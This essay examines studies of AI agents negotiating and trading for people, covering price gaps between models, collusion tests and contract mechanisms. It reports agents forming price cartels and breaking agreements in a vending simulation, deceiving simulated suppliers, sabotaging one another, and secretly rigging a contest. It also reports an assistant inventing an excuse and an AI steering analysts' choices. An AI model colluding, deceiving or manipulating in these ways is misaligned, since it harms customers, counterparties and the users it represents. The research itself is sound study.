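
Opus also made mistakes that could hurt the person it represented. The person who bought the broken folding bike had asked for an assistant that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In an all-Opus market, this assistant opened by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend on any bike, which gave a seller little reason to go much lower. The seller's assistant asked for $75, the buyer's assistant offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

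The price effects give the buyer and the seller each a reason to pay for a better assistant. But if both switch from Haiku to Opus, the equation predicts a price only 23 cents higher, so they would divide the gain almost exactly as before and each would pay more for an assistant.

Some of the extra deals may also have come at other people's expense, since an item that one assistant bought was no longer available to the rest. The three markets that didn't count, two of which included Haiku, averaged about 199 deals, compared with 186 in the real one, so weaker assistants did not obviously reduce the total number of deals.

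The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Anthropic points out that completed sales are not a random sample and that Opus may have picked better opportunities, which would exaggerate its advantage on price. A stricter comparison used the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Opus sellers also got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this larger gap is less reliable because the two averages probably cover different goods.

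### Why people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* concluded that people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out.

Part of the explanation is that each loss was small and the goods had no standard price. People averaged between five and six deals per market, so a gap of about $2.50 per deal adds up to roughly $15. Someone who sells an old lamp for $10 can't easily tell that another assistant would have got $12.68, because both prices seem reasonable.

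The fairness question also did not measure the assistant's skill. If the bike's owner would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80, then $38 and $65 both leave each side better off than no deal, and either person could sincerely call either price fair.

Participants ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced each one. Each result was a bundle of different purchases and sales. A person could easily prefer a bundle with a book they really wanted to one with a bargain on something dull, even if the assistant had overpaid for the book by $3. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle.

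These numbers are too small to establish that people didn't notice the gap. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Opus users were more satisfied with their deals by about 0.2 points out of 7, which could also be chance. The fairness averages are hard to interpret too. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an overcharged Haiku buyer and an underpaid Haiku seller would pull the average in opposite directions, leaving it near 4.

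The survey therefore supports a weaker claim than The Decoder's: the disadvantage was clear in the prices, but any effect on people's opinions was too small for the survey to detect. Customers in an ordinary market would have less information than these participants, because they would see one result instead of four.

Talking to the assistant wouldn't necessarily help them. A Russian news report, The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, describes another experiment by the company, in which 50 professional analysts used Claude to advise a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices between two defensible methods, and a secret coin toss decided which method Claude argued for. The analysts chose that method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without Claude's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated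 Claude's arguments, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from Claude.

The researchers had deliberately strengthened Claude's preferences. The analysts weren't negotiating, and those who used AI worked faster and made fewer serious mistakes. Still, a principal who asks an assistant whether it got a good price may adopt the assistant's view and mistake it for their own.

### What a short interview leaves out

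When the participants in Project Deal met to exchange their goods, one man found that his assistant had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The assistant had worked out his taste very well but lacked the information that he had no use for a second board. If the board was worth less to him than it cost, the deal left him below his fallback, even if the price was good.

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured how well assistants understood the people they represented. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a report by the Swedish business site Realtid, 201 employees in six offices took part. Each chatted with Claude about their reading, then sent an assistant onto a trading floor to swap a book.

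The 61% match between assistants and principals came from a ranking of ten books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical assistant ordered about 27 of them correctly. Reversing two novels that someone likes almost equally does little harm, but ranking a manual above a book by a favourite author could spoil the exchange.

If the errors were spread evenly over all pairs, an assistant that compared the book it held with one on offer would pick the wrong one 39% of the time. Like the assistant that reversed the farmer's priorities, it would count a bad trade as a success.

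Anthropic found that the assistants traded well once trading began, and that the market fell short of its potential mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. A person can therefore be the smaller party for reasons unrelated to money or models. Someone who finds it hard to explain what they want, or has only five minutes to do it, can do worse than a more articulate person with an identical assistant.

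The researchers compare AI agents with human agents. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Realtid reports that the researchers think AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The ranking of ten books is a simple version of such a test. Before a pay negotiation, an employee could rank ten sample contracts with different combinations of salary, holiday and working hours, and correct the assistant where its ranking differed. This would take the employee more time, but it could catch an expensive mistake before the other side saw an offer.

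### Ruthless and cooperative instructions

Some participants in Project Deal wanted a tough assistant. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another preferred to seem nice, because the people on the other side were coworkers.

Telling an assistant to bargain aggressively had no clear benefit. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on whether an item sold.

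However, participants chose their own instructions, which Claude later classified as aggressive or non-aggressive. Participants who gave aggressive instructions may have differed in other ways, such as owning things that were harder to price.

In Project Swap, the researchers told half the assistants to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless assistants did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's report on Anthropic's paper. Switching the model from Haiku to Opus improved the result by about 0.12, six times as much. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the comparison depends less on luck in a single exchange.

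If the two effects are additive, an Opus assistant with cooperative instructions would beat a Haiku assistant told to be ruthless by about 0.10. A person with little money would gain much more from access to Opus than from telling Haiku to be ruthless. However, changing the instructions costs nothing, while Opus costs more than Haiku, the company's cheapest model.

Cooperative instructions therefore left their own principals about 0.02 worse off. This gap alone doesn't establish whether the instructions helped anyone else, because it could arise in different ways. For example, if each ruthless assistant took 0.01 from a cooperative one, the two groups would end up 0.02 apart, but the average over everyone would be unchanged, so cooperation would have created no overall gain.

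Suppose a cooperative assistant gives up a book that its principal values at 0.80 for one worth 0.78, which lets a colleague move from 0.40 to 0.70. The principal loses 0.02 and the colleague gains 0.30. This isn't a Pareto improvement, since the principal is worse off, and people who trade only books can't make a side payment to compensate. But if every assistant did this, each principal could expect to be the one who gains some of the time, and nearly everyone might be better off. A ruthless assistant would still do slightly better than the cooperative ones by accepting such favours and never returning them.

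The gap of 0.02 is consistent with both explanations, so it measures the temptation to be ruthless rather than the benefit of cooperation. The temptation is small, and a principal who cares about their colleagues could reasonably resist it. Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how an assistant should strike this balance.

Instructions had little effect in both markets, but in the MIT competition, differently written prompts produced quite different results. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts and demographic characteristics affected how their agents performed. One possible reason is that the winning MIT prompt gave the assistant a method, while telling an assistant to be ruthless changes only its attitude. A smaller party that can't afford a better model may therefore still gain from a better method.

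### Advice, coaching and delegation

The assistants in both of the company's markets had complete control once trading began. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people decide each turn how much control to hand over. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and their final sample was 243 people in 81 groups of three.

Each player received coloured chips and learned privately what each colour was worth to them. Each turn, one player proposed an exchange, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, so each player had three chances to propose. Participants earned $10 plus a bonus based on their gains, which averaged $4.50.

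Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help available in each:

- The advisor recommended a move and explained it, and the player could change it before sending.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it.

All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore them on any turn. The researchers scored each group by dividing its gain by the largest gain that its chips and values allowed. They scored each player by dividing the player's gain by the same group maximum.

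| Help available | Group score | Average individual score | Players who made all their own offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.537 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Advisor | 0.543 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| Coach | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.191 |
| Delegate | 0.621 | 0.207 | 0.218 |

Groups that could use the delegate did about 16% better than groups without AI. After a correction for testing three kinds of help at once, the probability of such a result by chance was 0.10, so the evidence is suggestive at best. In addition, the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two experiments.

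### When someone else delegates

The last column of the table is most relevant to people who don't have an assistant or don't want to use one. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers scored 0.218, which is 22% above the level without AI and slightly above the 0.201 scored by players who delegated at least one offer.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of trade the delegates proposed. People trading without AI often stuck to cautious one-for-one swaps, which feel fair but miss opportunities. A swap of unequal numbers of chips can leave one side much better off without costing the other anything. Suppose the proposer values a red chip at 20 cents and a green one at 60, and the other player values both at 50. Swapping one red for one green earns the proposer 40 cents and the other player nothing. If the proposer instead gives seven reds for three greens, the proposer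 still gains 40 cents, but the other player gains $2.

The delegates made more offers like this. In the trades that went through, people who accepted a delegate's offer gained more than people who accepted an offer made without AI, while the delegate's own principal gained slightly less on average. The researchers split the total improvement per person, 0.028, between the two groups:

0.028 = p × 0.022 + (1 − p) × 0.039

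Players who delegated at least one offer improved by 0.022 over the level without AI, and players who made all their own offers improved by 0.039. These figures imply that p, the share of players who delegated at least one offer, is about 0.65. Roughly half of the benefit therefore went to the third of players who never delegated.

The benefit to these players is uncertain. After correction for multiple tests, a benefit at least this large would have a probability of 0.16 of arising by chance. The players also chose not to delegate, and those who felt confident enough to do so may have been better traders to begin with. The advisor games are some evidence against this explanation, because players who declined the advisor's help with offers scored only 0.162, but different people declined in different games. Some of the players who made their own offers also let the delegate respond to other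 people's offers.

If the benefit came from delegates' generous offers, players whose partners delegated more often should have gained more, but Zhu and colleagues found no clear relationship in a further analysis (p = 0.44). They suggest that it matters whether a game has any good offers, not how many. That is possible, but players received at most six offers from partners per game, so the benefit may also have been partly luck.

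If the benefit is real, it complicates the lesson of Project Deal, where a more skilled assistant gained largely at the other party's expense. The bike sale involved only a price, but players with chips of several colours could find swaps that helped both sides, as the chain and the farm did. The other party's stronger assistant is therefore less of a threat when it can still find new gains, provided it shares them. The delegates in this experiment shared the gains they found, perhaps because a rejected offer would have earned their principals nothing.

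### The cost of keeping control

For a future game, 44% of participants wanted the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Many of those who chose the advisor liked making the final decision. Yet results with the advisor were barely better than without AI, although it ran on the same model as the delegate.

People often changed or ignored the advice. They sent the advisor's proposed offers unchanged 70.6% of the time. When they used the coach, they kept their own original offer 69.5% of the time and almost never changed their minds about whether to accept someone else's offer. Zhu and colleagues argue that these interventions filtered out the large, uneven trades that would have helped both sides.

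A right of approval can therefore help or hurt a smaller party. It would have saved the man with two snowboards from his purchase, and in the simulated group orders it helped people keep what they had asked for. But someone who approves only offers that look balanced may reject the ones that would benefit them most. The researchers suggest showing people what would have happened under other choices, or giving them a short period in which to veto a delegate's move. In the chip game, showing each player's dollar gain from a trade of seven red chips for three green ones might help even more, though the other player would have to reveal their values first.

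Participants also had little reason to trust the delegate. They were deliberately not told that the model did better than people at this game, and each person used each kind of help in only one game. Those who trusted AI more at the start used it somewhat more. People might delegate more after seeing good results, or stop after one bad trade.

### Which losses these experiments could detect

The chip game is the weakest test of whether a delegate understands its principal, because the researchers supplied the values, so nobody had to explain to the delegate that a green chip was worth 60 cents. The game tests whether people accept help once an assistant knows what they want. It doesn't show whether any individual ended up below their fallback, because one member's loss may not show in the group's score.

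Of the three experiments, Project Deal and Project Swap give the better evidence about misunderstanding, and only they compare a stronger model with a weaker one. Their results agree in direction, but the sizes can't be compared because one is $2.68 on second-hand goods and the other is 0.12 on a scale for books. The company that makes the models ran both experiments, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its more expensive model is worth having. Reports in The Decoder and Realtid confirm that the company published these figures, but not that another team would get the same results.

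None of the three experiments measured harm to people outside the market. In Project Deal, though, one assistant invented a fact, which suggests a risk to participants. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home that it had made up. The visit went ahead and no one seems to have minded, but an invented rival offer or deadline could badly mislead the other side.

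The stakes were low in these experiments. The employees were volunteers from an AI company who would see the other party at work the next day, and in Project Deal they were spending the company's money. When asked, 46% told Anthropic they would pay for such a service. The players in *Choose Your Agent* were more varied, but they risked only part of a small bonus.

In Project Deal, a random draw decided who got the weaker model, which made the comparison fair. In an ordinary market, income may decide. Realtid reports that Michelle Vaccaro, whose team ran the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could bring negotiating skill to people who had never been able to afford a representative, but that the gap could widen if the strongest agents went mainly to those with the most resources. A seller who needs cash by Friday and can afford only the cheapest assistant would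 then have two disadvantages, and these experiments measured only the effect of the weaker assistant.

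## Tests of whether assistants keep agreements, and who pays

The assistants that traded for real people had little chance to break an agreement, because in Project Deal the employees handed over the goods themselves, and in the chip game a computer carried out each trade. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, gives models much more opportunity to cheat.

Each model starts with $500 and a vending machine and runs its business for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the final bank balance is the only score. All the machines stand at the same location, and the models can email one another, trade goods and send money. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in this test against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew their rivals were AI models but saw only human names.

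*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes how one agreement formed and collapsed. Each model paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. Sol proposed that nobody sell it for less than $2.15, and the other two agreed. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched the lower price. In response, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus. The management answered every such message by saying that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never acted.

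That left retaliation as the only enforcement, and matching a price cut is a weak form of it. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them. At $2.15, each sells 30 and earns $19.50. By charging $2.14, Sol sells all 90 and earns $57.60. If the others match its price the next day, each machine again sells 30 bottles and earns $19.20. Sol gains $38.10 on the first day and loses 30 cents a day afterwards, so its losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain. If the rivals instead sold water at cost for two days, Sol would lose $39, enough to deter it. But each rival would give up about as much as Sol, and a seller short of cash might not last two days.

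Vending Times reports that Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts don't show which model was the least reliable, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. According to Pogled.info's *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*, a Bulgarian commentary, Opus started or joined a price-fixing arrangement in all six of its runs. The commentary also says that Opus resold goods wholesale to its rivals at a discount if they kept to minimum retail prices that it set, and threatened a price war when they refused. The commentary is second-hand, but Vending Times also mentions the wholesale business and the pressure on prices.

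Breaking agreements had no obvious payoff. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Both Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* say Opus won the competition with $11,182, but that figure is its average from the version of the test where each model runs a machine alone.

Other models behaved differently in the same simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that in a set of separate business simulations, the newer Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

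In the most recent test, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the models colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games. The suppliers were simulated too, but a farm selling to an assistant like this would want a signed record of the terms and payment before shipping its goods.

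### Price floors and the people who pay them

The water agreement shows why the number of broken promises is a poor measure of harm. Suppose competition among the three sellers would push the price down to $1.60. Customers would then buy 120 bottles a day, and the sellers would earn $12 in total. With a price floor of $2.15, customers would buy 90 bottles and the sellers would earn $58.50. If the sellers share the sales equally, all three end above their fallbacks, so the floor is a successful coalition for them and a Pareto improvement among them.

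The customers lose more than the sellers gain. The 90 people who still buy water pay 55 cents more each, or $49.50 in total, while the sellers gain $46.50. Another 30 people go without, although each valued a bottle at more than $1.60. Sol's breach saved customers only one cent per bottle, but they would have been much better off if the agreement had collapsed completely. An assistant that always keeps its word therefore benefits the other members of a cartel at their customers' expense.

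Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) saw language models raise prices together well before these simulations. In their experiments, pricing agents in markets with few sellers quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. Small changes to seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. One cause was the agents' concern about starting a price war. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions.

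Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand game, where customers buy from the cheapest seller. In standard theory, competition in a single round pushes the price down to cost. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

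The researchers then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. This can cost customers as much as an explicit agreement, but it is a harder case for competition law because there are no messages to find. Anthropic doesn't say how far above 10 the matched prices settled, so the cost to customers is unknown.

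All the sellers had the same costs, so the same price floor suited them all. A seller with higher costs might need a floor of 14 when its rivals preferred 12, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rivals would accommodate that seller or drive it out.

Anthropic links the collusion to a more general tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice. This helps sellers match prices, but it doesn't make their promises reliable. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which cut everyone's rewards.

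### Truces that cost the users something

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. It put three copies of a Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a fourth machine, and at first no agent knew the others existed. Each test lasted up to four hours, and the researchers repeated it 120 times per model.

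With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged one another's work, but how the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic counts a truce only if all three agents agree to a resolution. It counts the conflict as ended by force if one agent locks the others out, and as ended in passivity if all but one give up. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The more capable models did not always avoid force. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done.

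Many of the agents that made peace apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. That is probably the best result available to three users who want incompatible things. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. In one run, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let the others notice.

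Nothing forced the losing assistants to honour the result, so this is a rare case of assistants keeping an unfavourable agreement without enforcement. But the loss fell on their users. Suppose each user values getting their own language at 30. A fair draw would be worth 10 to each of them on average. A contest that Rust is almost certain to win is worth nearly 30 to the user who wants Rust and almost nothing to the other two, neither of whom agreed to it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) comments on the study.

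The three agents in each run had the same abilities and the same access to the program. A weaker agent might have lost control of the program before anyone proposed a truce.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

In the vending simulation and the conflicts over the program, nothing outside the agents made them keep their agreements. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) instead studied contracts that take effect automatically. Its agents used reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

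One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all of them accept, they remain free to act as they like, but the contract moves reward between them according to what they do:

new reward of agent i = Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), with θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ = 0

Here, s is the situation, a is the list of everyone's actions, Rᵢ is agent i's original reward, and θᵢ is what agent i receives or pays. The payments add up to zero, so a contract can't create reward by itself and can only make a different action worthwhile.

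In the one-off trade between the chain and the farm, a lone cheat got 50 and its victim got 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a party that breaks the agreement pays the other 25. A lone cheat and its victim then get 25 each. Keeping the agreement is now better whatever the other party does, because it gives 30 instead of 25 if the other keeps it and 25 instead of 10 if the other breaks it.

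Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, if the agents can see everything that happens and write detailed enough contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game, so empty threats have no effect.

In the proof, the agent that proposes the contract can take the whole gain, because it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that can include a payment on signing. The chain could therefore demand 20 from the farm for signing. The chain would end with 50 and the farm with 10, which is what the farm would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues call this clearly unfair in some settings. They suggest that designers limit the size of the payments, although this may reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals isn't a simple solution either, because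 the largest total is then no longer guaranteed.

They tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents:

| Game | Temptation | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect while others cooperate | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Keep your money while others invest | Each agent pays for what it doesn't invest |
| Harvest | Eat apples faster than they grow back | An agent pays for eating an apple where few are left |
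| Cleanup | Eat apples while others clean the river that feeds the trees | The others pay for each piece of rubbish an agent removes |
| Emergency Merge | Reach a junction ahead of an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars behind it, and cars ahead pay the ambulance |

In the public goods game, everything that N agents invest grows by 20%, and they share the result equally. With four agents, a unit of investment returns only 0.30 to the investor, a loss of 0.70. If the contract charges θ for each unit that an agent holds back, investing pays when

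θ > 1 − 1.2/N

The charge must exceed 0.70 with four agents and 0.85 with eight. Each agent then invests everything and gains 0.20, instead of investing nothing and gaining 0.

In the two simplest games, agents with contracts earned far more in total than agents that trained separately or could only give one another gifts. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reached the largest possible total at all three group sizes. For the more complex games, agents had to practise under random contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. Trained this way, they almost always earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and separate training did best.

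These results are all totals, so they don't show whether the proposer kept most of the gain, as the theory predicts. The best-performing version of the training method also weakened the veto. In its second stage, only two agents besides the proposer had a say in whether a contract took effect, so in a group of eight, five had no say at any one time.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation among language models

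*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return.

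Without any mechanism, all the models except the ageing GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
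- **Mediation:** each model designs a mediator with a published plan, the models vote for one, and each decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts:** the models propose and vote in the same way on a set of payments, which apply automatically if everyone accepts.

In the table, 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects (its fallback), and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

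| Mechanism | Average | Best model | Worst model | Average after switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.09 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players. The models came closest to full cooperation with contracts and mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, which explains much of the difference between contracts and mediation. A group often needed only one well-designed proposal, which made proposing easier.

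Mediation and contracts had the highest averages but also the widest gaps between models. The best and worst models were 0.63 apart under mediation and 0.69 apart under contracts, compared with 0.15 under repetition. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, which is more than it would get if everyone cooperated, so the excess came from other players. Claude scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Claude and GPT-4o scored slightly lower with contracts than with repetition, by amounts well within the margin of error, although the average was much higher with contracts. Every model did better with contracts than with no mechanism.

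The last column can falsely reassure a weak party. The average approaches 1 largely because users stop choosing the models that do badly. Against the population that remains, GPT-4o would score only 0.37 with contracts and 0.25 with a mediator. A household that can't afford to switch from GPT-4o would keep getting those low scores while everyone around it cooperated almost perfectly.

Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and extra information seemed to make it worse. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, and a few defectors may have been enough to reduce cooperation across the whole group. This is discouraging for a small supplier that hopes a good record will lead strangers to treat it fairly. However, none of the six models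 is a leading one today.

A record also helps an assistant only if it can tell who is lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic notes that today's agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". If reputation systems spread, people with cheaper assistants may take the longest to notice cheating.

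### How unequal the parties were

Most of these experiments gave the parties equal positions. The vending businesses all started with $500, the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game had the same costs, and the players in *CoopEval* had the same fallback. The main inequality in *CoopEval* was in the models' skill.

Emergency Merge is the clearest exception. For every step of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and a car loses 1. If a car can save the ambulance one step by waiting one step, both are better off when the ambulance gives the car between 1 and 100 points. The ambulance has far more at stake, but it is the only party that can propose a contract, so in theory it could offer the car barely more than 1 point. Contracts greatly increased the total points compared with separate training. The published results don't show how the ambulance and the cars divided the increase.

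The trust game also has unequal roles. Both players get 4 if neither cooperates and 10 if both do. If only the first cooperates, it gets 0 and the second gets 20. A farm that delivers before payment is in a similar position to the first player, because it depends on the chain's honesty. A contract can solve this by making the second player hand over more than 10 if it keeps everything. Claude proposed a contract that made cooperation stable in 83% of cases, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. The models played both roles and the headline scores combine the two, so it isn't clear how much of the harm from failures fell on the first player.

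None of the experiments varied what the parties could fall back on without an agreement, although the theory of repeated trade predicts that a party with better alternatives is harder to hold to an agreement. None included a deposit, an escrow agent or an authority that imposed penalties at its own discretion. Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of programs that read each other's code to later work. The argument that these mechanisms would protect a smaller party still rests mainly on theory.

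Tewolde and colleagues also warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude. With 90 bottles a day, a contract that fined any undercutter more than $38.10 a day would have kept the price of water at $2.15. The same kind of contract would make the chain pay the farm on time. When Sol asked the management to punish Opus, it was asking for help with a price-fixing agreement that Sol had broken first. An authority that enforced every agreement without checking whom it harmed might have granted the request.

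## Law and commercial practice

Companies that let AI negotiate for them mostly use it to buy from suppliers. Fortune (2021) reported that a chatbot from the start-up Pactum was negotiating contracts for Walmart and the electrical distributor Wesco, and that the shipping company Maersk was testing it.

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers to negotiate would have cost more than it was worth. Walmart made these negotiations affordable by using a chatbot. The chatbot negotiates with people at the suppliers, so only Walmart, the larger party, has an assistant.

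*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a gradual move from AI that helps human buyers to AI that closes deals by itself. According to the version published by the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, a person at Maersk approves each final agreement, while Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom use semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. Walmart's system agrees restocking terms for some frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale and signing binding contracts.

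### What suppliers get

Pactum, the vendor, says that its agents run up to 10,000 negotiations at once, that the fastest negotiation took 87 seconds, and that 85% of Walmart's suppliers would rather negotiate with a bot than with a person. None of these figures measures the terms that suppliers got. A supplier might prefer the bot because it is quick, or because nobody at Walmart had negotiated with that supplier before, and still get a poor price.

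Revilla and Saenz are academics, and MIT Supply Chain Management says their article draws on more than six years of research, including studies of major companies. But the results they describe are the buyers'. Vodafone made significant savings, and Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The system may have found swaps that helped both sides, or it may have learned how low each supplier would go, and the buyer's savings would look the same either way.

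Independent measurements of what suppliers gain or lose are hard to find. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers want to compete on more than price, and that newcomers often suspect buyers of using automated negotiations only to put pressure on existing suppliers. If an existing supplier charges $100 and the buyer uses a newcomer's $92 offer to talk it down to $92, the buyer gains $8, the existing supplier loses $8 and the newcomer has wasted its time. Software makes it easy for a buyer to collect many such offers.

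Payment dates matter as well as prices. Procurement Magazine (2026), in a promotional article, says that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to discuss payment terms and price discounts. Suppose the farm borrows at 12% a year and the supermarket chain at 5%. Paying a $10,000 invoice 30 days earlier saves the farm about $99 in interest and costs the chain about $41, so any discount between those amounts leaves both better off. An assistant that simply pushes for payment 30 days later gains the chain about $41 and costs the farm about $99, but the chain's accounts record a saving.

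### When an agreement binds the principal

The law on forming contracts has covered automated deals for decades. Anthropic's April 2026 statement that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", reported by NDTV Profit, is too sweeping in this area.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. The Act applies only when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from how they behave.

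The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom the system's actions are attributed. If they haven't, each action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it.

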